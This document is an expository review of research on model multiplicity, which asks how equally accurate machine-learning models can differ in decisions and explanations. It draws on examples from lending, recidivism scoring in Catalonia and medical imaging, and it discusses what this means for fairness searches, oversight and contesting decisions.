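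Critics also object that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, work out when a firm can reasonably stop. They measure disparity as the difference in selection rates, so a model that approves 60% of one group and 48% of another has a disparity of 12 percentage points. The search has four steps:

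1. Fix a training procedure that includes some randomness, and reject any model that misses a set level of accuracy.
2. Decide what it costs to train one more model, c, and what a one-unit reduction in disparity is worth, b.
3. Train models one at a time, and keep the one with the lowest disparity on test records.
4. Stop when the expected reduction from one more model is no greater than c/b.

If each model costs $2,000 and the lender values each percentage point at $50,000, it can stop retraining once the expected gain falls to 0.04 points. The lender cannot know that gain exactly because it hasn't seen the models it might train next. The algorithm therefore calculates an upper limit on the gain that holds with high probability, even though the lender checks the results as it goes. The lender can then show this limit to a court or its own compliance team as evidence that further retraining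 would have achieved little.

Hays and colleagues tried this on public credit and housing datasets with several standard types of model. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains became extremely small after fewer than ten. Searching by retraining therefore takes little compute for models of this size. However, the disparity could still be large when retraining stops helping. For example, if every model the procedure can produce has a disparity of at least 10 points, the search will never get below 10.

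The model a search selects also tends to look better than it is. Suppose 60 models all have a true disparity of 12 points, and the test measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The lowest measured disparity will be about 9.7 points. Hays and colleagues' guarantee allows for this, because it concerns the selected model's true disparity. A lender that runs a simpler search should measure the selected model again on fresh records.

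To reduce the disparity further, the lender has to change more than the seed. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds a "horizontal" search across types of model to the usual "vertical" search, using mortgage lending as its case. It also describes a method for linear classifiers that either finds the least discriminatory model that meets a firm's business constraints or establishes that no linear model meets them. Retraining networks any number of times could not give such a definite answer, but the method applies only to linear models.

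*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on fair-lending programmes. Many said that their firms would look for a less discriminatory model if the current one failed the firm's own disparity test. Search methods and disparity tests both varied greatly from firm to firm, and participants attributed the variation in tests partly to a lack of clear guidance from regulators. A few described developing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of a benchmark.

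Whether a loss of 1–2% counts as equal performance depends on the size of the test. With 100,000 test records and two models that disagree on about 5% of them, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is about 0.07 percentage points. A gap of 1 point would then be a real loss, which the lender accepts for the sake of fairness. The law is unclear about how much accuracy a firm must give up. Hays and colleagues read the case law to mean that firms need not bear significant costs, but cannot reject an alternative just because it costs something. Firms may not have to give up any accuracy. *Model Multiplicity* cites work by Rodolfa and colleagues, who reduced disparities in criminal justice, housing and education with little or no loss of accuracy.

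### Using explanations to tell the models apart

A search that looks only at accuracy and approval rates leaves to chance what the model bases its decisions on. An explanation can help by showing which member of the Rashomon set the lender has. Black and colleagues mention two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data but had different explanations, one citing gender and the other citing income and tax payments. Comparing explanations helps only if they are true, however, and a developer can also deliberately select a model whose explanation misleads.

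Researchers often check an explanation by comparing it with a supposed ground truth, such as the weights of a linear model. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object that the usual comparisons miss differences between models. Many check only whether the explanation has the right features in the right order with the right signs. An explanation that scores perfectly for a model with weights (0.7, 0.3) also scores perfectly for one with weights (0.99, 0.01), even though the second feature barely affects that model's output.

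They argue that a score for an explanation should depend on the person and on the model, and should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike any real record. Their method, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its main features predict the model's decisions:

1. For each person, keep the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the people in the data who are most similar to her on those features alone.
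3. Predict the model's decision about her from its decisions about them.
4. Report the share of all the model's decisions that this recovers.

Suppose the lender in the income-and-deposits example approves the top half of applicants and has plenty of records. For the rival model, with weights (1.1, −0.1), an explanation that names only income would score about 99% on AXE, and one that names only deposits about 89%. For the best model, with weights (0.5, 0.5), both would score about 95%. AXE would therefore correctly show an overseer that the rival depends mainly on income and that the best model depends equally on both. But AXE ignores signs, so it would give an explanation of the rival the same score whether it listed deposits as helping or hurting an applicant, and would miss the contradiction that matters most to her.

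*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality, on ten altered models of lending and criminal-justice data. Each model decided by race or gender but had a misleading explanation. AXE scored the correct explanation higher every time, with scores between 0.955 and 1 for the correct explanations and between 0.68 and 0.77 for the misleading ones. Of two older measures, which are based on how far the output moves when the inputs are altered, one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

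The test was easy in some respects. The models depended on a single feature, and Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with one important feature. A model that relies on many correlated features would produce much closer scores, like the two 95% scores above.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes choosing among accurate models by the quality of their explanations. The method checks whether a model's attributions are consistent with its predictions, which requires no known right answer. On housing prices and wine ratings, explanation quality varied with the dataset, model type and explainer. A lender could sensibly use this method to break a tie, but it would select the model that SHAP or LIME describes most reliably, which may not be the one whose reasons the records best support.

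### When there are more qualified people than places

All of these searches assume that the Rashomon set contains the alternatives worth having. Jain and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption with the idea of allocation multiplicity. When qualified people outnumber the available places, many different selections are equally good, but a set of good models may produce very few of them. Ganesh and colleagues list allocation multiplicity among the forms of multiplicity that have received little attention.

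Suppose a clinic has ten places on a programme and 25 patients who would benefit equally. It can fill the places in over 3.2 million equally useful ways. Standard practice is to rank patients by a model's score and take the top ten. Even 1,000 good models, each producing a different top ten, would cover only about 0.03% of the possibilities. Their lists would probably overlap a lot, because the models learned from the same records. If those records understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor, every good model may leave the same patients out.

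This means that a search may not find the least discriminatory option. A clinic could show that no good model has a smaller disparity than its own, even though a fairer and equally useful selection exists that no good model would make. Even if different institutions choose different models, a rejected person may not get another chance, because all the models may rank her low. A majority vote among good models also cannot correct a mistake they all share.

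The clinic could instead draw lots among the 25, which would give each patient a 40% chance. But it would first have to decide who qualifies, and if it used a model for that, the model's blind spots would affect who entered the draw. The objection is weaker for a lender with enough money to approve everyone who meets its threshold, because approving one applicant does not displace another. The objection also does little to weaken the case for choosing a simpler model.

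### What a record of the choice must contain

An outsider who sees only the deployed model cannot tell whether the lender chose it for its fairness or noticed the fairness afterwards. To check, she needs a record of how the lender made the choice.

- The candidates include every model that the lender trained, with its type, settings, seed and training data, and not just the finalists. Black and colleagues would add the practical limits on the search, such as money, staff and available data, so that others can judge whether the lender looked hard enough. If the lender used a stopping rule, the record should state the rule and when it took effect.
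- The tolerance needs a performance measure, a set of test records and a reference model. A lender that uses several measures should give a separate tolerance for each.
- The criteria need thresholds, an order of priority, reasons and the date when the lender fixed them. A lender that wrote them after seeing the results could have fitted them to a favourite. The record should also say how the lender chose among models that met them all.
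- The comparison of explanations should use the same method, background records and applicants for every finalist. It should report how often the main reasons differed and whether this affected the choice.

Once the outsider has every candidate's scores, she can apply the written rule to see whether it picks the deployed model. She can also retrain a few rejected candidates to check their recorded scores.

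A lender might record that it trained 300 models, that 40 came within half a percentage point of the best in accuracy, and that six of those had an approval gap below 3 points. Of those six, it chose the one with the fewest features. For most refused applicants, the main reason was existing debts in four of the six models and a short credit history in the other two, including the deployed model. If the lender had kept only the deployed model's explanation, nobody could later find out that the main reason was different in most of the finalists.

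## Case studies of decisions about people

A lender that kept no record of its other candidate models can't say how many applicants one of those models would have treated differently. Researchers can estimate such numbers by training alternative models on records of real people. Most work with public datasets that no institution uses to make decisions, but a 2026 study of prisoners in Catalonia drew on the records behind a working system.

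### Reoffending in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk that an inmate will reoffend. It combines 43 features in a logistic regression and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff use the result in their own evaluations, which judges consider when they decide on parole. Staff can lower a score, but prosecutors have reportedly still cited the original high score to oppose release.

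Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used official records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They trained possible replacements for RisCanvi rather than studying alternative versions of it. Each replacement adds up whole-number points for a person's features and predicts a return to prison if the total reaches a threshold. They restricted the points so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score.

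Their search for good scoring systems had three steps:

1. Use integer programming to look for the system with the fewest errors, giving reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight overall, and repeat this with ten random seeds.
2. Starting from each result, look for systems within 1% of its performance whose error rates differ as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.
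3. Keep every system that comes within 5% of the smallest difference found.

Singh and Castillo tested 78 models on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of them. For the rest, more than 550 people, the prediction depended on the choice of model. Two models picked at random still gave the same prediction 91% of the time, because in most of the disputed cases only a minority of models differed from the rest.

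Models this inaccurate could have disagreed far more. Singh and Castillo derive a formula for the minimum rate of agreement. For 78 models that are wrong in 35% of cases on average, roughly the error rate of the systems from the first step, the minimum is 54%. The actual agreement was much higher because the models mostly erred on the same people. When they disagreed, the person's score was usually close to the threshold.

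The 30% figure probably understates how many predictions some good scoring system could reverse. The search ran out of time before proving that its results were the best possible, and it kept only a few models from each run. A separate search for each person, like the one Marx and colleagues used to measure ambiguity, could find more reversals, but Singh and Castillo leave that for future work.

The 78 models often made the same prediction, but the points they assigned to individual features varied widely. A scoring system's points are its explanation, so two models could both predict that a prisoner will reoffend, but for different reasons. The study reports how much the points vary, but not how often the main reasons for a person's prediction differ between models. The variation could also undermine recourse, since a new model may assign few points to something that a prisoner has spent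 a year improving.

### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. For a yes–no prediction, this means a prisoner is predicted not to reoffend if at least one model predicts that. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with the single scoring systems from the first step of the search. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people who reoffended and on those who did not.

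| Method | Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | Reoffenders predicted not to | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| Single scoring system (average of ten) | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

The policy would wrongly predict reoffending for about 200 fewer of the people released in 2019 than a single scoring system would, but it would miss nearly 80 more of those who did reoffend. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this would reduce public safety, and note that RisCanvi misses far more reoffenders.

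A weakness of the policy is that its results depend on how many models the developer trains. Adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so a developer with 1,000 models would clear more people than one with ten, without learning anything new about them. An overseer would need to fix the set of models in advance. Each prisoner's score and explanation also come from one readable model, but that model may differ between two prisoners with similar records.

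### Medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five research collections of medical images for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. None of the networks was in clinical use. The main experiments used 50 copies of each of four network types for each collection. Copies of the same type started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

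An image counts as affected if the 50 copies don't all give it the same label. The share of affected images ranged from 1.2%, for one type of network on blood cells, to 50%, for another type on breast ultrasound. The share of affected patients could be different because one patient may have several images.

Some of this disagreement may come from models that are not equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues treat two networks as equivalent if the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap, and by this standard all but two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments qualified. But the breast ultrasound test has only 156 images, so its intervals are wide enough that networks can count as equivalent even when their accuracy differs by up to 16 percentage points. A stricter test compares two networks on the same images. Under this test, only 12% of the other copies of one type of network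 were indistinguishable from the best copy on abdominal CT scans. That comparison is harsh, since the best of the 50 copies probably owed some of its score to luck.

To reduce the conflicts, Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten networks into an ensemble that labels an image only if all its members agree. Otherwise it abstains, and a doctor would decide. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The last column shows how often a second ensemble gave the same label to an image that the first had labelled, counting abstentions by the second as disagreements.

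| Images | Lowest error of any copy | Agreement between two single networks | Agreement between two ensembles of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 5.2% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Retinal scans | 9.1% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 16.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 9.6% | 90.0% | 87.9% |

Two ensembles that each require ten votes will very rarely give opposite labels, but one may label an image on which the other abstains. The drop for breast ultrasound therefore does not mean that the ensembles contradicted each other more often. Suppose that 95% of training runs would give a patient's scan the same label. Ten networks would all agree on that label only about 60% of the time, so one hospital's ensemble might diagnose her automatically while another's sent her to a doctor. Abstaining prevents most conflicting diagnoses, but the random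 seed still partly determines which patients a doctor sees.

Abstaining does not prevent errors that the networks share. Two of the networks disagreed about only 3% of the chest X-ray labels, but the best of the 50 was wrong about 17%. If two networks each have that error rate, each makes about nine in ten of the other's errors. An overseer who took 97% agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled.

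Using a larger network helped much more on some image collections than on others. Black and colleagues had warned that more flexible models could increase multiplicity. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced one network with a version almost four times as large, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on both the retinal scans and the breast ultrasound images. The share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 9.9 points for the retinal scans and 12.8 for the ultrasound. On the other collections, neither figure changed by more than 0.7 points. Copies of the larger network also disagreed about some images that every copy of the smaller one had labelled correctly, so a hospital that upgrades would still need to check which patients are worse off.

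Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. Their experiments measured how often the label varies, but not how often the rationale does, or how this variation affects treatment or patients' health.

### Deciding which cases a person should review

A unanimous vote uses only the networks' labels, so it cannot separate a narrow agreement from a confident one. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, from September 2026, proposes a score that uses the predicted probabilities. For a yes–no prediction, the score is

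consistency = |average probability − 0.5| − average change under small perturbations

The first term, the ensemble margin, is the distance of the models' average prediction from the decision threshold. For the second term, the method adds a little random noise to the case's internal representation many times and measures how much each model's probability moves. If the models give a case an average probability of 0.80 and the noise moves their outputs by 0.04 on average, the score is 0.26. If the noise moves them by 0.20, the score is 0.10. Cases below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer. (Some of the paper's formulas reverse this rule, but its algorithm and its account of the results follow it.)

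The experiments used public datasets for judging film reviews, recognising paraphrases, and predicting people's income or whether they would open a bank deposit. For each task and type of model, the researchers fine-tuned a language model repeatedly and kept 100 versions whose error was within 3 percentage points of the best. They used this pool in place of the full Rashomon set, which nobody could list, and tested how well ensembles of 1 to 30 models reproduced the pool's selection of cases for review.

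On the paraphrase task, about 40% of errors escaped review with a single model, compared with about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement after three models came by the time the ensemble had ten. An auditor who can obtain about ten retrained versions could therefore estimate fairly well which cases the larger pool would flag. An auditor with only the deployed model can still compute the score, but would miss many more errors.

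This approach requires a lot of human work. The paper allows the share of cases sent for review to exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. The error rate on the paraphrase task is about 17%, so reviewers might have to check nearly a third of cases. The paper also assumes that reviewers always judge these cases correctly.

A theorem in the paper shows that an ensemble's score approaches that of the full set as the ensemble grows, but it gives little support for using as few as ten models. Suppose every good model's probability for a case is within 0.05 of their average, and the auditor tolerates an error of 0.01 in the score, as the experiments do. Reducing just one of the three terms in the theorem's failure probability to 5% would then take about 740 models. The bound is described in the paper as conservative, so the case for small ensembles comes from the experiments.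 The theorem also covers only cases on which the good models already give similar, stable predictions.

A high consistency score is weak evidence that the models use the features in the same way, because the second term measures how far each output moves, not which features move it. In the income-and-deposits example, the rival model and its mirror image give the applicant at (1, 1) the same score and respond equally to random noise on average, but her deposits help her in one model and hurt her in the other.

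### Editing the models until they agree

When similarly accurate models disagree about a case, a developer can try to remove the disagreement instead of sending the case to a person. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose three methods for this in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* and test them on public datasets, including COMPAS and US census records. For each dataset, they kept the 25 best models from a search over five model types, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks.

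Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, works as follows:

1. Find the two models that disagree most on a set of validation records.
2. Collect the records on which one of them predicts a clearly higher probability than the other.
3. Check which model fits the recorded outcomes worse on those records, and shift its predictions towards both the outcomes and the average of all 25 models.
4. Keep the shift only if it reduces that model's error, and apply it to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.
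5. Repeat until no pair disagrees much or no further shift helps.

Suppose a credit model predicts an average default risk of 70% for the borrowers in such a group, the 25 models predict 60% on average, and 50% of the borrowers actually defaulted. If the developer gives equal weight to the outcomes and the 25 models' average, the method lowers the model's predictions for the group by 15 points, to an average of 55%.

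Pairwise reconciliation reduced how often two models' probabilities differed by more than 5 percentage points. The reduction ranged from 91% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset. Compared with averaging the models, accuracy was 0.7% lower on COMPAS and 0.3% to 2.6% higher on the other datasets. But these results cover only disagreement among the 25 edited models. Another team that started with different models might reach a different consensus, so the two teams could still treat the same applicant differently.

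The method can't find errors that all the models share, so Haghighat and colleagues add "local patching", which compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of the most similar validation records. Local patching alone reduced accuracy on every dataset. They think this may be because they used only five similar records.

Their third method, outlier correction, is harder to defend for decisions about people. If the models on average strongly predict one outcome for a training record but the opposite happened, the method reverses the recorded outcome and can then retrain the models. This makes sense if the recorded outcome is a clerical error. But if nearly every model predicted that a man would reoffend and he didn't, his record is evidence that the models are wrong about people like him, and the method would relabel him as a reoffender.

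Reconciliation also makes decisions harder to explain. In the credit example, a borrower's predicted risk falls by 15 points because two models disagreed about people like her, and that disagreement is not a fact about her finances. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. The lender could then explain that model, but the paper does not test whether the model's explanations would be more stable than those of the models it replaced.

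### What the public thinks

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 American adults recruited online. Each read about one of eight invented uses of AI, including detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits, putting employees on probation and upgrading airline seats. Participants rated the model's fairness, then rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with the first.

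Overall ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.70), whether the stakes were high or low. Participants were more inclined to doubt the fairness of the outcomes than the decision to use a model at all. The survey's design may partly explain the small effect. Participants received a general explanation of multiplicity and learned that it was common before they gave their first rating, so some may already have taken it into account.

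Participants had much clearer views on what to do when the two models disagree. They chose repeatedly between pairs of options, some of which carried a small extra cost:

- let a human expert decide
- train a more complex model
- use the original model's decision anyway
- choose at random
- always give the person the better outcome (where the scenario allowed it)
- always give the person the worse outcome

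Participants preferred the human expert. Random choice was the least popular option, although some philosophers recommend it and Black and colleagues see a case for it among private lenders. Participants also strongly opposed using the original model and ignoring the other, which is what most developers do. Their preferences varied with the stakes and with whether the decision was a reward or a punishment.

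These results support sending disputed cases to a person, at least as a way to gain public acceptance. They do not show that the decisions would be more accurate or less arbitrary, since two experts may disagree too. The participants also imagined being subject to a decision rather than supervising one.

### What overseers make of several explanations

Participants in the survey saw that two models could reach different decisions, but not that they could reach the same decision for different reasons. None of the studies of prisoners, medical images, human review and reconciliation explained one person's case under several good models and counted how often the main reasons changed. The studies are good evidence that the choice of model can change decisions about people, and the Catalan scoring systems are a strong hint that reasons vary even where decisions don't. An overseer who wants to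 know how often explanations disagree still has to rely on retraining experiments such as those of Brunet and colleagues, which used public datasets.

A limited search of the research literature found no experiment that showed overseers explanations from several good models and measured the effect on their judgement. *VAR* (2025) mentions two tools for showing people several models: TimberTrek, a viewer for sparse decision trees, and GamChanger, an interactive tool for additive models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues that showing people the whole set addresses what may be the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning, how to incorporate human interaction. This argument supports building such tools but does not test whether overseers make better decisions with them.

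Extra explanations could also do harm. An overseer who sees five different sets of reasons for one refusal might rightly become cautious, or might pick the set that matches what she already believed. To test this, researchers could give some loan officers only the deployed model's explanation and give others the explanations from several other good models as well. They could then ask both groups which reasons would remain if the model were retrained and which refusals they would send back for review. Singh and Castillo call for a similar test of their own proposal with the staff who would use the scores, to learn how they interpret scores from different models and whether their decisions become more accurate.

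## Whether explaining the deployed model tells an overseer why its decisions come out as they do

An overseer who asks why the lender refused an applicant could want to know three different things. Suppose the lender in the income-and-deposits example deployed the model with weights of 1.1 on income and −0.1 on deposits. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both features scores 1.0, which is below the 1.2 the lender requires.

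| Question | Answer in this case | What the overseer needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which features moved this model's output? | Her income added 1.1 to her score and her deposits took off 0.1. | An accurate explanation of the deployed model |
| Why did the lender use this model and not an equally good one? | It came out slightly ahead on a test of 100 borrowers, which would happen by luck about one time in six. | A record of how the lender chose |
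| What in the world makes the outcome likely? | Higher income and higher deposits both improve the outcome, by equal amounts. | Evidence about borrowers that does not rest on one model |

Explanation software addresses only the question in the top row. But "your deposits counted against you" sounds like a claim about borrowers, and in this case that claim would be false.

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, lists four things that an explanation might set out to explain:

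- how the model produces outputs for inputs close to a given one, which is what LIME describes
- how the model turns inputs into outputs in general
- why a particular input led to a particular outcome, and what change would have led to another
- how the model captures real patterns in the data

Only the last item concerns how the model relates to the world. The list leaves out the lender's choice of model, although Hancox-Li argues elsewhere in the paper that transparency should cover the development process as well as the finished model.

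### The case for a single explanation

A lender can argue that an overseer needs only the explanation of the deployed model, because that model scored the applicant and the rival models played no part in the decision. If the explanation describes the deployed model correctly, it gives the true reason for the refusal. Similarly, an investigator who reports that a car crashed because its brake pads had worn out has explained the crash, even if the driver nearly bought a different car.

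The argument is stronger because an analyst's choices, such as the tolerance, determine which models count as rivals but do not affect how the deployed model reaches its decisions. An overseer who collected explanations of 100 other models might also overlook the one fault that mattered, such as a debt wrongly recorded on the applicant's file.

The argument assumes that the explanation is correct, which is hard for post-hoc methods to guarantee. Hancox-Li describes experiments in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made small changes to the inputs of nonlinear models. The outputs stayed stable, but the LIME and Shapley explanations often changed drastically. Income records are never perfectly precise, so an error too small to affect the decision could still change the reasons an applicant receives. A lender with a readable model, such as a short decision tree or the linear model above, avoids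 this problem.

Even a correct explanation may not be enough, depending on what the overseer wants to do with it.

### Debugging, and predicting what the model will do

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that unstable explanations might be acceptable if the only aim is to debug a model. Hancox-Li replies that this depends on what debugging includes. A developer who wants to check that the model follows its own equations needs to examine only that model. If she sees a negative weight on deposits, for instance, she can look for a mistake in the code that prepares the data. Rival models can also help, because if their weights on deposits range from negative to positive, that would suggest the sign comes from correlated features rather than a mistake.

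A developer who wants to improve the model has to know which patterns are real so that she can design better features or decide what other data to collect. She might conclude from the deployed model that deposits hardly matter and stop recording them. This would do little harm while income and deposits rise and fall together, but the lender would lack information it needs if the two ever diverged.

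An overseer also doesn't need the rival models to predict the deployed model's output. If she knows its weights, she can work out its score for any applicant, even one unlike anyone in the test. A local explanation of a deep network covers only inputs near one case, so she would need stress tests to predict the network's output for other inputs.

Predicting whether the output will be *right* is harder. Suppose the lender expands into a region where people spread their money over several banks, and the correlation between income and recorded deposits falls from 0.95 to zero. If both features affect the outcome as before, the deployed model's error will rise from 1.036 to 1.72, while the error of the model with equal weights will stay at 1. The overseer could not have learned this from the explanation of the deployed model alone. Comparing it with the other model would have shown her the risk,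 because the two disagree most about applicants whose income and deposits diverge.

### Learning what makes the outcome likely

Hancox-Li's main claim is that an explanation meant to reveal real patterns should be robust. In other words, several methods that are at least partly independent should arrive at the same explanation. Philosophers of science have long treated robustness as a sign that a result is real, and Hancox-Li applies their reasons to machine learning:

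- If models with different assumptions lead to the same result, the result does not depend on the assumptions that differ.
- If a result survives small changes to the data, small measurement errors probably did not produce it.
- Independent methods are unlikely to fail together. If three methods each have a 30% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 2.7% of the time.

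By this standard, a single model is poor evidence about the world when equally good models have different explanations. Hancox-Li's example is Dong and Rudin's analysis of recidivism data, in which models that relied less on race relied more on criminal history. A court that looked only at a model that relied little on race could not conclude that race was unimportant in the data.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the models are independent. Good models trained on the same borrowers share any gaps and errors in those borrowers' records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies. Hancox-Li leaves open how independent the models in a Rashomon set are. If three models each have a 30% chance of being wrong but all share the same flaw, the chance that all three are wrong stays close to 30%.

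Many researchers read explanations of one model as facts about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One paper used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to infer what satisfies hotel guests. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

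To test how misleading this practice is, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained many types of model on each dataset and explained the best one with SHAP and LIME. On average, both methods recovered the direction and relative importance of the features well. In the worst cases, however, the rank correlation between SHAP's ordering of the features and the true ordering was only about 0.5, and LIME got the direction of effects right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Of the data properties they varied, correlation between features harmed the explanations most.

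More accurate models generally had better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. On one dataset with 20 features, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. One feature ranked first in one model and 11th in another. Averaging the explanations of such models helped SHAP recover the direction of effects, but the explanations for some datasets were still very misleading.

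Disagreement between models' explanations can at least serve as a warning that an explanation may be wrong. The more the ten models' SHAP rankings agreed, the closer the best model's ranking tended to be to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Agreement between the models' *predictions* was barely correlated with the ranking's accuracy (0.09). Agreement between explanations was a weaker guide to the direction of effects (0.33).

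The models in these simulations had access to every feature that affected the outcome, unlike models trained on real lending data. With real borrowers, all the good models could rely on the same proxy, like the registered telephone in the German Credit example. Wang and colleagues recommend using post-hoc explanations to propose hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

### Justifying a decision

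A refused applicant will probably take an explanation as a justification, whatever the lender intended. Hancox-Li takes this point from Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter and argues that it changes what the lender should say. People expect a justification to rest on a real pattern, for example that borrowers who repaid in the past tend to repay again. They would also feel that the lender had withheld something important if they learned that 100 other explanations would have served equally well.

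How much the lender needs to disclose therefore depends on the audience. An experienced data scientist already knows that developers reject many good models, so she can put an explanation of one model in context. Giving a layperson the same explanation by itself is, for Hancox-Li, "a form of miseducation". The lender could avoid the worst of this by adding that other models were equally accurate and might have led to different reasons. This would correct a false impression, but the applicant still would not know whether her own reasons were among those that differ between the models.

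Hancox-Li also warns that an organisation could pick a model whose explanation makes race and gender seem unimportant, a tactic other researchers call x-hacking. An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani suggests that this would work. They generated several explanations of a black-box model that predicted whether to release defendants on bail. All the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well, but participants found those that left out race and gender much more acceptable. When participants could explore different explanations with a tool, most did not trust it. The explanations were all of one model, so people might react differently to explanations of several good models.

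The bail experiment used misleading explanations. An organisation with many good models to choose from could get a similar benefit from a true explanation, by choosing a model whose explanation looks favourable. An overseer could detect this only from a record of how the organisation selected the model.

### Contesting a decision

An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs grounds to overturn it rather than recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true probability of repaying, given the features the lender uses, is above the lender's threshold. Even a perfect model would make some normative mistakes, because a borrower may lose her job or win the lottery, but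 it would make no epistemic ones.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations, combined with sound intuitions about lending, can reveal an error somewhere near an applicant's record. They also show by counterexample that such an error does not establish that the model is wrong about the applicant herself. Suppose the lender approves people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. An applicant's true chance is 60% for the loan she requested and 59% for a slightly larger one, but the model predicts 60% and 61%. A LIME explanation might show that asking for more money would raise her score, which she would rightly find absurd. The model is wrong about the larger loan but right about the one she requested, so the lender was right to refuse her under its own rule.

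Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. One may show the rejected applicant that the model would approve someone almost identical to her. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's approval rather than her rejection.

The paper names three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- The lender has a fact wrong, and correcting it changes the decision.
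- The applicant has relevant evidence that the model did not consider. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce her drafts and handwritten notes.
- Equally well-supported models make conflicting predictions about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem about conflicting predictions. They define the Rashomon set as the models that the lender's selection process could have produced if the developer's choices were drawn at random, rather than by a limit on loss. They prefer this definition because such models perform similarly and also reflect the developer's background knowledge. The theorem assumes that the deployed model is itself a random draw from this process and that the applicant's recorded features are correct. Under these assumptions, the probability of an epistemically incorrect decision about her is at least the share of models that approve her or the share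 that refuse her, whichever is smaller.

Given a loan applicant's features and the lender's threshold, only one decision is correct, so either every model that refuses her is wrong or every model that approves her is. If 70% of the models refuse her and 30% approve her, at least 30% are wrong.

This is a good reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The theorem limits how reliable the lender's process can be for someone with her record, but it doesn't establish which models are right. If the 70% that refuse her are right, the refusal was correct. The bound is also lowest when the applicant's complaint is strongest. Suppose 95% of the models would approve her, but the lender deployed one of the 5% that refuse her. The bound is then only 5%, although she seems to have an excellent case. An overseer should therefore look at what share of the models approves her,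 what share refuses her, and which group includes the deployed model.

The theorem also covers only decisions, so the bound is zero if every model refuses the applicant, even if each does so for different reasons. And it assumes a random draw, so it does not apply to a lender that can show good grounds to think its chosen model is more accurate than the rest.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling applicants how much a set of models disagrees about their case. The lender would sample these models at random and build them without reference to the applicant. They acknowledge that training several models to the same standard could burden the lender. Checking the effect of a factual error requires no extra models. If the file includes a debt that the applicant has already paid off, removing the debt and rerunning the deployed model shows whether the decision changes.

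Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that contesting a decision requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, one explanation of one model can be enough. If a job applicant learns that the model would have offered him an interview had he been white, he has grounds to complain, whatever other models would have done.

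A rejected job applicant may never receive the explanation that would reveal discrimination. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so an employer could disclose only that another year of experience would have got him the interview. (Huang and Grote call this the "Rashomon problem", using the term for many explanations of one model rather than many models.) Discrimination may also appear only in a combination of characteristics, such as being both white and male. With three yes–no characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are over 1,000.

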